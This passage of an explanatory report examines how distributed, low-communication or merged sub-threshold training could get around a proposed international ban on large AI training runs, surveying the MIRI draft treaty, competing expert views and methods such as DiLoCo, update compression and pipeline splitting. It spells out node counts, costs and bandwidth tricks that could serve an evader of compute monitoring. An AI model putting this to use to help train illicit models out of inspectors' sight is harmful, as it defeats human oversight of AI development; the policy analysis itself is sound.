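# Distributed and sub-threshold training as a way around a global ban on large AI training runs

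## What a training-run ban limits, and where the gap lies

A training-run ban is a proposed international rule against training any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want to hold off AI systems too capable for people to control. They propose to limit computation because large amounts of it require specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Developers might get around the ban in two ways. They might train one large model across many groups of chips in different places, each too small to need declaring, or carry out many permitted training runs and combine the results.

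### Training compute, and why the chips sit together

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The standard estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^24 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the largest published open model by this measure.

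*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused measures. FLOP measures how much calculation went into a model, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or cluster of chips can calculate. The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and policy papers count other hardware in "H100-equivalents".

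No single chip could train a large model in a useful time, so developers split the work among many. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, several full copies of the model (replicas) each train on a different part of the data. After every step, the replicas exchange their updates so that they all continue from the same weights. At two bytes per parameter, one update for a 100-billion-parameter model is 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, which Rahman calls standard in modern data centres, carries that in four seconds. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection takes almost four and a half hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

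That is the main reason developers put their chips in one building and connect them with very fast links. Rahman adds practical reasons: staff can maintain everything in one place, and chips that share memory recover more easily when one fails.

Training in large data centres helps regulators, because a building with tens of thousands of AI chips is hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, finds that most monitoring and enforcement schemes depend on training happening in large, identifiable data centres, an assumption it calls "increasingly fragile". The reason is low-communication training, a family of methods that let distant copies of a model train together while exchanging far less data than ordinary training needs.

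### No ban is in force

As of late 2026 there is no global ban on large training runs. Existing rules that mention training compute impose duties on developers, but a developer who meets them may train a model of any size. Rahman lists the main ones. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports above 10^26 FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million.

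An international ban is still only a proposal. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece from June 2026, calls for one, and the American measures it describes go no further than voluntary reviews before release and export controls on particular models. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue talks for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. Those talks did not cover training runs, but they give some idea of how slowly diplomacy on a related subject moves.

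The ban discussed here is only a proposal, and its most detailed version is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist today.

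### The two limits in the draft treaty

A workable ban needs to limit both training runs and unmonitored hardware. The limit on runs is the amount of training compute above which a run is illegal. Because outsiders can't measure that compute directly, the ban also needs a registration threshold, which is the size above which a cluster's owner must declare it and accept monitoring. This threshold caps the speed of unmonitored hardware, and therefore how much anyone can compute without being monitored in a given time.

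Scher and colleagues set the limit for a training run at 10^24 FLOP. A developer may carry out a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after its government has handed over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors have approved the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

A stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. Here the draft counts any training of a model older than the treaty as post-training, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP. Many of them have open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Since governments can't recall those files, they can only try to stop people from building much further on them.

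The run limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that pace held for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* also gives algorithmic progress as a reason for the level, along with the strength of existing models.

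The registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. In 2025 that much hardware cost about $500,000, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues wanted a threshold that very few private individuals would exceed and that would make a prohibited run impractical on undeclared chips. They were wary of going lower because small clusters are hard to find. They expect even 16 to be a challenge for inspectors, but say the threshold might have to drop to 8.

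### Other proposals draw the lines elsewhere

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits in the leading proposals. It covers the MIRI draft, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Runs banned above | Runs reported, licensed or monitored above | Limits on speed |
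|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, registered |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20, both for the speed at which a model runs |

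Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals, but their main argument does not depend on it. Aguirre's speed limits apply to how fast a finished model may operate, so they are not registration thresholds for clusters like MIRI's.

The run limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which reflects different aims. Aguirre's cap was higher than the compute used to train any model by March 2025, when he wrote, so it would not have affected existing systems. The MIRI draft would forbid new models on the scale of ones companies had already released.

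### What sixteen chips can do

The compute a cluster delivers is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times utilisation, times the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work, and it is always well below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data.

The largest cluster that could stay unregistered under the MIRI draft has 16 H100s. Working in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation, it would perform 16 × 990 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15, operations a second. It would take about 160 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

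Scher and colleagues estimate two years, assuming 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, despite its lower precision. Either estimate is long for this industry. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, argues on economic grounds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. An evader has fewer alternatives and might be more patient, and Rahman allows two years in his model of an evader.

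A single unregistered cluster is therefore not much of a threat. In nine months it can perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15 percent of the run limit. The five-year and two-year figures both assume one cluster, but an evader would use more. Seven such clusters would cross the limit in nine months if they lost no efficiency by working apart. They would lose some, and how much is a technical question, but the registration threshold achieves little once small clusters can cooperate.

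The same calculation gives a different result for *A Narrow Path*. If its 10^17 FLOP per second is read as a limit on cluster speed, the largest unlicensed cluster has about 100 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, that cluster would take nearly 800 years to reach the ban at 10^27 FLOP, and reaching it in nine months would take more than a thousand such clusters. Reaching the licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take only eleven. A high run limit is harder to evade with small clusters, but it also allows much larger models to be trained openly.

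### One run in many places, or many runs in one model

The two ways around the limits have little in common except that both are forms of compute structuring. This means splitting a job into parts so that no part crosses a legal threshold. The name comes from banking, where people split a large cash deposit into several small ones to avoid having it reported.

When a developer spreads one training run over many small clusters, the copies of the model have to exchange updates during training. This still counts as one run, so it is illegal if its total compute exceeds the run limit, however many sites it uses. The developer gains secrecy because each group of chips (each node) is below the registration threshold. The evasion works only if training still succeeds over slow connections and nobody notices the nodes.

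A developer can train several models in separate runs, each under the run limit, and then merge them by averaging their weights or joining them as parts of a larger model. The runs don't need to be connected during training. The merged model may be no better than its parts, and the law may count the runs together. Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft, which define and impose the limits, contain no explicit rule for adding runs together.

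*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Spreading a run undermines the first condition, and combining runs, if it works, undermines the second.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose building compute caps into chips, accept that someone could split a large run into many small ones that each respect the cap. They suggest verifying across whole systems, with added measures such as cluster-size limits or central licence servers, but admit that split-up work may be hard to detect when nobody links the records of separate clusters.

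### Distributed and decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) draws a useful distinction between two terms that policy writers often use interchangeably. Distributed training uses several physically distant pools of chips under one coordinator. Decentralised training uses chips provided by a community of contributors, without a central coordinator.

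The largest companies already use distributed training routinely. The biggest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 households, which is difficult to get at one site. Kryś and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one data centre. Those are large facilities that would be registered under a ban anyway. Decentralised training is done by start-ups such as Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-1 on contributed chips on different continents. That model was much smaller, at about 10 billion parameters. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that no training protocol was fully decentralised yet, though some developers were aiming for that.

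Distributed and decentralised runs pose different enforcement problems. A covert distributed run has an owner who can be prosecuted and who has strong reason to keep it secret. A decentralised run must recruit contributors, which is hard to do in secret, but it may have no owner to prosecute and no single place where an official could shut it down. Rahman's evader is a well-resourced developer with many undeclared nodes, so his case is distributed training as Kryś and colleagues define it.

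### Illegal already, but hard to enforce

Under the MIRI draft, a developer can't legally avoid registration by splitting its chips into seven clusters of 16 H100-equivalents and training one model across them over the internet. The registration rule covers any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents that meets one of three tests: the chips are in the same place, the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or the chips are "networked to perform workloads together". The seven clusters meet the last test, so they legally count as one undeclared cluster of 112 H100-equivalents.

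Article V also bars the obvious workarounds. Small stocks of chips may stay undeclared only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster, moves them between sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Governments may not break up large clusters to escape the rule. The draft would also restrict research on distributed and decentralised training. Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, whatever hardware it uses.

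An inspector can see whether chips share a building and how much capacity the cables between them have. Low-communication training evades both tests because its nodes are far apart and their connections can be slow. The remaining test is whether the chips are working together. That depends on what they are doing, which an inspector cannot determine from the outside of an isolated rack of 16 chips.

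Scher and colleagues say they set the bound to make this kind of subversion difficult. Rahman, who is also at MIRI and commented on their draft, concluded six months later that recent training methods "enable exactly this type of violation". He proposes amending the registration rule to limit memory as well as speed. In his account, nodes below the monitoring threshold give off too little heat and draw too little power to stand out, so enforcement has to rely on network monitoring and in-person inspections. To prove a violation, an inspector who found 16 chips in a rented office would also have to show that they were training the same model as chips elsewhere, because the treaty allows 16 chips on their own.

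## Four views on whether the gap defeats a ban

Specialists disagree about how much this enforcement problem matters. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, thinks limits on training compute won't last. Rahman, at MIRI, thinks a better definition and several kinds of detection can save the draft treaty. Others think people overstate the danger, because splitting up a run doesn't make chips easier to get. Koopmanschap and Barten think a ban depends on dangerous models continuing to need a lot of compute.

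### Ball: a limit tells developers how small to cut

Ball made his case in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He wrote it in the autumn of 2024, just after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The essay is about thresholds that trigger reports and safety duties, but its argument also applies to a ban, because a developer has more reason to avoid a ban than a reporting duty.

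Ball starts with a dilemma for any compute threshold. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, including small ones that nobody meant to regulate. A government can raise the threshold to spare them, but developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so the abilities of today's largest models soon appear in much smaller ones that fall below the raised threshold. Ball's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which he describes as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. He also thought SB 1047 would probably have missed OpenAI's o1 models, which give better answers when they compute for longer after the user asks a question.

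Developers can use distributed training to stay below a threshold on purpose. Ball discusses proposed "know your customer" rules, under which data centres would have to identify anyone renting enough compute to train a large model. Lawmakers set a minimum size so they don't burden every customer. In his view, that minimum gives anyone who wants to avoid the rules "precise instructions for how to do so". The customer can split the run into three or four pieces, or many more, and stay below the threshold at each data centre.

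The argument works only if splitting a run becomes practical, and Ball admitted that nobody knew whether it would. It was unclear how many sites a run could use, how far apart they could be, and whether they could belong to different companies or use different hardware. He expected progress because almost everyone in AI research wanted it. Large companies would like to pool their data centres to avoid the limits of local power supplies. Start-ups could share spare chips, and universities, which have a few hundred GPUs each at best, could combine them. Chinese developers wanted a way to cope with American export controls. But he thought it unlikely that training would ever spread to millions of personal devices.

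Ball concludes that governments should assume they do not control AI. If they try to control it, he expects something like the war on drugs, with development moving out of sight and governments ending up with less control than before. He would rather governments build the institutions and laws needed to keep order in a world with powerful AI.

Ball has since given other reasons to oppose a ban. In late 2025, after a period as a White House adviser, he debated Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In his opening statement, which appears in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball said any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want. He argued that researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so the ban would have to exempt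 some chosen group. That group would have a monopoly, which he said might amount to a "global governmental cartel". He also doubted that countries would cooperate. These objections would apply even if inspectors could enforce a ban perfectly.

One reader who replied to the 2024 essay on Hyperdimensional accepted the technical point but was more pessimistic about its consequences. The reader thought decentralised training would weaken nearly every AI rule with real enforcement behind it, whether or not the rule uses a threshold. Because governments can't easily control ideas and people have rights, the reader argued, it is far better to switch off the data centre of a company that refuses safety tests than to jail its staff. Decentralised training would remove the option of switching off a data centre.

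### MIRI: a narrow ban can close the gap

Rahman agrees with Ball about much of the problem but not about the solution. He concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold, and that the gap is growing. He thinks the ban can survive if its drafters correct the definition of a cluster and combine several ways of catching evaders.

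Rahman explains the correction in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The drafters had assumed that nobody could train a large model over a home internet connection. Under his memory limit, an owner would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the cluster is too slow for the limit on speed to apply.

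In the simplest kind of low-communication training, each node holds a full copy of the model, so the memory at one node limits the model's size. Under the new rule, an evader could train a model too small for the compute spent on it or divide each copy among several nodes, but both waste compute. Rahman estimates that the evader would need about five times as many nodes to get a model of the same quality.

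Extra nodes make the other measures more effective. People have to buy, install and maintain the hardware at every site, and any of them might report the operation. An inspector who finds one node may find evidence that leads to the rest. Distributed training also needs more chips than a single cluster to get the same result, so an evader has more to hide from a chip registry.

Rahman rates chip registries with location checks and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups, but he rates no measure above "medium" against a government. Caps on internet speed would also work well against private groups, but he rejects them because they would place an extreme burden on everyone else. He expects the memory limit not to affect research workstations and standard AI servers, so he considers the repair narrow.

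He seems to have become slightly less confident. In April 2026 he wrote that the new definition "closes the distributed training loophole". In the full paper, a month later, he claimed only that the definition makes evasion expensive and complicated, and that governments can restore monitoring if they add the other measures.

### The scarcity argument: a split run still needs the chips

A developer who spreads a run over fifty sites needs at least as many chips as one who uses a single site. Kryś and colleagues write that low-communication training "does not imply that less of it [compute] is needed". If few organisations can get that many chips, a government can watch those organisations and worry less about where they put their hardware.

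Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argued along these lines in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in Transformer in March 2025. They wrote that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity, across all their sites, to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and that governments can track what those companies buy. Firms that rent out computing already know which customers use a lot of it, and could spot someone splitting a run among them if they shared that information. This answers Ball's know-your-customer example, because his evader stays below the threshold at each data centre but exceeds it in total.

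A newcomer would have to buy chips during a shortage and find somewhere to put them. The article argues that each site would still be too big to keep secret, and that linking smaller sites would take so much new fibre-optic cable that the construction would attract attention. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

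The article includes a caveat about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This kind of training needs fewer updates between chips than pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, developers may no longer need large sites or dedicated cables, though Erdil cautioned that researchers understood it less well.

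Jaime Sevilla reaches a similar conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on slow connections. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), he judges that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, but doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips this decade. Their largest training runs had used about a thousandth of frontier compute. Companies that could afford the chips have little reason to try, because they can build more efficient data centres. Even so, Sevilla thinks these projects limit what governments can regulate if enforcement relies on training happening in large data centres.

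Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Those companies can quickly adopt any useful technique that decentralised projects invent, and most others can't afford the fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of an advanced chip. They conclude that export controls on chips will remain useful.

### Koopmanschap and Barten: the compute needed may fall

The scarcity argument depends on dangerous models needing a great deal of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten consider what happens to enforcement if that requirement falls. Their starting principle is that any hardware that could be used to break the agreement must be under its control. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the chips they already monitor, make sure new chips enter the system, and find hidden chips.

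They expect monitoring known chips to remain possible, because inspectors can check each chip or, as a last resort, cut its power. Tracking new chips should also work for some years, because so few factories can make them. Finding hidden chips gets harder as facilities get smaller, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more such buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times MIRI's registration threshold.

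Two trends push the ban towards that weak point. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, so governments have to keep lowering the run limit. Better hardware and low-communication training make any given limit harder to enforce, because the same compute fits into smaller facilities or can be spread across several.

The MIRI draft cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given result. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. One unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, at 40 percent utilisation, could do that in a little over three weeks, so an evader would no longer need to split the run.

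The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research. Rahman assumes that under such a treaty, training would become only 50 percent more efficient each year. After four years, the same result would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a year on the same cluster. The ban's future therefore depends heavily on whether governments can slow research, a question Koopmanschap and Barten leave for later work.

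They don't claim that a ban must fail. If governments track every new chip, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. But enforcement gets harder over time, as some supporters of a pause admit. *Implementing a Pause internationally*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accepts that a pause may have to last many years and that cheaper hardware will make the banned models easier to build in the meantime.

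### Opponents who fear that enforcement would have to reach everything

Some opponents of a long pause see the same trend as a reason not to start one. They argue that a pause has no natural end, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the rules would have to cover smaller clusters, then ordinary computers, and eventually the research itself, since a small group can discover a better algorithm. Any country that stayed outside the agreement could become enormously rich, so someone would have to force every country to join. In their view, a ban could last for decades only under something close to a global police state, which would itself be a disaster.

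Critics have made a similar objection to Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies by comparing the plan to the rules for addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections under those rules, but most other people don't notice them. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published by If Anyone Builds It, argues that a halt is practical and that advanced AI chips are specialised enough to track with little effect on other computing.

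These replies are strongest for current hardware, but the objection is mainly about what happens after decades of progress. Alexander accepts that governments might have to limit or redesign consumer chips if production were on course to roughly double. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted the distinction between "AI chips" and other chips, arguing that they are ultimately all just computers.

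### Advocates who want AI out of central control

Some developers like decentralised training partly because it weakens central control. Alexander Long founded Pluralis Research, a start-up that works on it, because he fears what will happen if a few companies own the strongest models.

Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, compares AI to the American oil industry. Over thirty years, kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 and became much the same everywhere, yet Standard Oil ended up with a monopoly. Cheap, interchangeable AI models could likewise leave a few companies in charge, because large technology firms already own the products people would use them through. If AI then replaces much knowledge work, those firms will have extreme power. Long doesn't think open weights solve this, because they depend on rich companies giving their models away, and outsiders can't see the training data or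 help build the next model.

He also worries about access to the most powerful models. Pluralis Research's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* raises the possibility that companies will keep them from the public, which would put people who lack them at a severe economic disadvantage.

In Long's alternative, "Protocol Learning", many participants contribute chips and train a model together, but each holds only part of it and nobody ever gets all the weights. Since nobody can copy the model and run it elsewhere, users have to pay the network, and the contributors share the income. Long considers payment essential because he thinks volunteers will never supply enough compute.

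In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) answers the scarcity argument by accepting that many small devices may be less efficient than a data centre, but arguing that price matters less than the quality of the model. A network that attracted more compute than any company has could train the best model, and heavy use would cover the extra cost. He points to cryptocurrency mining as proof that payment can bring together enormous amounts of hardware. If he is right, a government that watched only the dozen largest owners of chips could miss the largest training run.

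Nobody could easily shut down a decentralised training network. Long (2024) acknowledges in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that decentralisation gets around central governance, but argues that his approach reduces the overall risk from frontier models. Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to the lack of an off switch. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good, though they see possible benefits. Wider access could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power, and owners of private data could let a model learn from their data without handing it over.

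Long has a commercial interest, since Pluralis had raised $7.6 million by March 2025, but others share his concern about concentrated power. Ball fears the ban itself would create a monopoly. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A tries to avoid both dangers by capping compute, making companies publish their algorithms, and letting 10 to 15 companies in several countries reach the same level.

### Where the arguments fit together

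MIRI's position and the scarcity argument can both be true today. Rahman's chip registry works better when chips are scarce, and an evader who needs extra chips is easier to catch. Heim and Pilz were mostly describing companies that train frontier models openly, while Rahman is concerned with a developer who trains in secret.

Scarcity protects a ban less if the limit is low, however. About a dozen companies could train a frontier model in 2025, but the seven small clusters would have cost only about $3.5 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in nine months if they lost no efficiency. A ban could also change the incentives behind Sevilla's forecast. He expects large companies to avoid training over the internet because they can build data centres, but a ban would take that choice away. Rahman thinks some developers might then accept the extra cost.

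Koopmanschap and Barten could be proved right later even if the other views are correct today. They agree with Ball that any threshold weakens as compute needs fall. Ball concludes that governments should rely on something else, while Koopmanschap and Barten want more work on detection, chip tracking and monitoring. The opponents who fear a police state accept the same trend, but think that keeping up with it would do more harm than letting the ban fail.

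### The questions in dispute

Six questions separate these positions:

- How good is a model trained over slow connections? Erdil thought ordinary internet links almost ruled out frontier training. Sevilla expects a modest loss of quality, and Rahman bases his case on connections of 100 megabits a second.
- How much compute could an evader or a decentralised network gather? Heim, Pilz and Sevilla expect chip ownership to hold them back, while Long expects payment to attract enough contributors.
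- What would a prohibited run cost, and who would pay for it? Rahman estimates less than $2 million to exceed the MIRI limit and billions to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the answer depends on where the ban draws the line.
- Can a developer merge many permitted runs into a prohibited model? None of the four main arguments depends on this. If it works, though, an evader wouldn't need to hide any clusters, and MIRI's new definition wouldn't help.
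- Can inspectors find small hidden clusters? Rahman relies on informants, chip records and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten think informants and records become less useful as sites shrink.
- How far down must the rules reach? MIRI would stop at the hardware of a well-funded university laboratory. Opponents of a long pause expect that line to keep moving until it includes ordinary computers.

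## Whether large models can be trained over slow connections

Erdil thought the internet was too slow for frontier training, while Sevilla thought engineers could work around the slow speeds. Erdil is clearly right about ordinary data parallelism, in which replicas synchronise after every step.

Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 steps. At every step, a node would have to send its gradient (a list showing how each parameter should change) and receive the average, at 32 bits per parameter each way. A home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second would need about eight days for each exchange, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years. A model could have only about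 600 million parameters if it had to synchronise within ten minutes on the same connection.

Researchers have since found ways to synchronise less often, send less data each time and keep the chips working while the data travels.

### Synchronising less often

The oldest of these methods is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic technique of adjusting a model slightly after each batch of data. In local SGD, each replica takes several of these steps on its own data without contacting the others. The replicas then average their weights and continue training from the average.

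Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models. The name stands for "distributed low-communication", and one round works like this:

1. All M replicas start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each replica takes H steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights).
3. Replica m calculates how far it has moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
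4. The replicas average these changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A separate "outer" optimiser applies the average: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ). Every replica starts the next round from θ_new.

Subtracting Δ from θ_old would give the average of the replicas' weights, as in local SGD. DiLoCo's outer optimiser instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves faster.

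In the 2023 experiments, training with eight replicas performed as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. Synchronising every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years in Epoch's example to about ten.

In this method, each replica trains on different data and drifts away from the others between synchronisations. Averaging once after 500 steps therefore gives a different model from ordinary training, which averages at every step. Only experiments can show how much worse the resulting model is.

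### Sending less each time

Quantisation means rounding the numbers in an update so that each takes fewer bits. According to Epoch, developers have used 8-bit updates in a public training run and 4-bit updates in experiments. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes each update an eighth of the size, which cuts the ten years to about fifteen months.

Another approach, sparsification, sends only the most important changes. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, use a version of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, which divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 32 largest from each. That is less than 1 percent of the update. Discarding the rest would lose a lot of information, so each replica keeps a running record, e, of what it has not yet sent. This is error feedback, and it works as follows:

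- Add the new change to the record: e ← βe + Δ_m, where β is slightly below 1, so that old leftovers gradually fade.
- Send the largest values in e.
- Subtract what was sent from e, and keep the remainder for the next round.

A parameter that needs many small changes in the same direction will eventually build up a large enough total to be sent.

Some distributed methods also synchronise the optimiser's records, which adds to the communication. AdamW, for example, keeps two running statistics for every parameter. In *Lordo*, Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026) compress these statistics, keeping only the main directions of change. They needed about a tenth of the communication of a method that used similar compression but synchronised at every step. Their models, with 125 million and 720 million parameters, had less than 1 percent higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts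 text.

These savings can be combined, but Epoch warns that each technique reduces quality somewhat and that nobody has tried many of them together at scale.

### Sending while computing

The fifteen months matter only if the chips have to wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times, so the network carries only part of the model at a time. Replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge in the averaged version a few steps later. Epoch estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary data parallelism does.

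If communication overlapped perfectly with computing, a run that needed fifteen months of computing anyway would lose no time to communication. Fifteen months is within the two years that Rahman's evader is willing to train.

Overlap causes staleness, meaning that a replica's weights have already changed by the time an update based on them arrives. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping two sets of weights and training them in turn. While the replicas train one set, the update for the other travels over the network. In a test on a 500-million-parameter model with four replicas and links of 500 megabits a second, a DiLoCo round took 101 seconds, almost half of it spent waiting for data, and a LACCO round took 54. The final models were almost equally good. But the links were eight times faster than Epoch's home connection, and the model was more than a thousand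 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with eight replicas and simulated how busy the chips would be on slower, consumer connections. At 100 megabits a second, ordinary training would keep them busy 1 percent of the time. DiLoCo, synchronising every 100 steps, would reach 36 percent, and a version that fully overlaps communication with computation would reach 56 percent. At 200 megabits a second, the overlapped version would reach 100 percent and process a trillion tokens in 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo, but its model was slightly worse after training on the same amount of data.

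Very large models need more than DiLoCo alone. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy half the time when training DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second. DiLoCo needed 1.7 if it synchronised every 300 steps, still 28 times the speed of the home connection. But they assumed each step took only 20 seconds, which requires a very powerful cluster at each site. Smaller nodes take longer per step, so they have more time to send their updates.

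### Models too big for one node

So far, each node has held a full copy of the model. DeepSeek-V3 wouldn't fit on a node small enough to go unregistered under the MIRI draft. Its weights alone take up 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a node of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. Training needs far more memory, because the chips must also store gradients and the optimiser state.

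Pipeline parallelism gets around this by splitting the model's layers among the nodes, so no node has to hold the whole model. The first node processes a batch through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the next. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the same route. Because data must cross the network at every step, the nodes can't save bandwidth by training independently for 500 steps.

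Slow connections hinder the training of large models less than that of small ones. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the data that nodes exchange but quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting. Epoch calls this the square-cube law. Pluralis has also reduced the size of the activations by up to 100 times. It restricts what each layer can add to them to a small set of directions, so a node needs far fewer numbers to describe them.

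Obeidi and colleagues combined this compression with SparseLoCo. They trained eight replicas, each divided into four stages, and cut the data passed between stages by 87.5 percent. For a 512-million-parameter model, the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) rose 3.8 percent, from 2.73 to 2.84. Better settings lowered it to 2.82. Compressing the data by 99 percent raised the loss by 8.1 percent. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, the milder compression kept chips busy more than 97 percent of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second.

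The higher loss is part of the price of dividing replicas to get around Rahman's memory limit.

### Nodes that fail or fall behind

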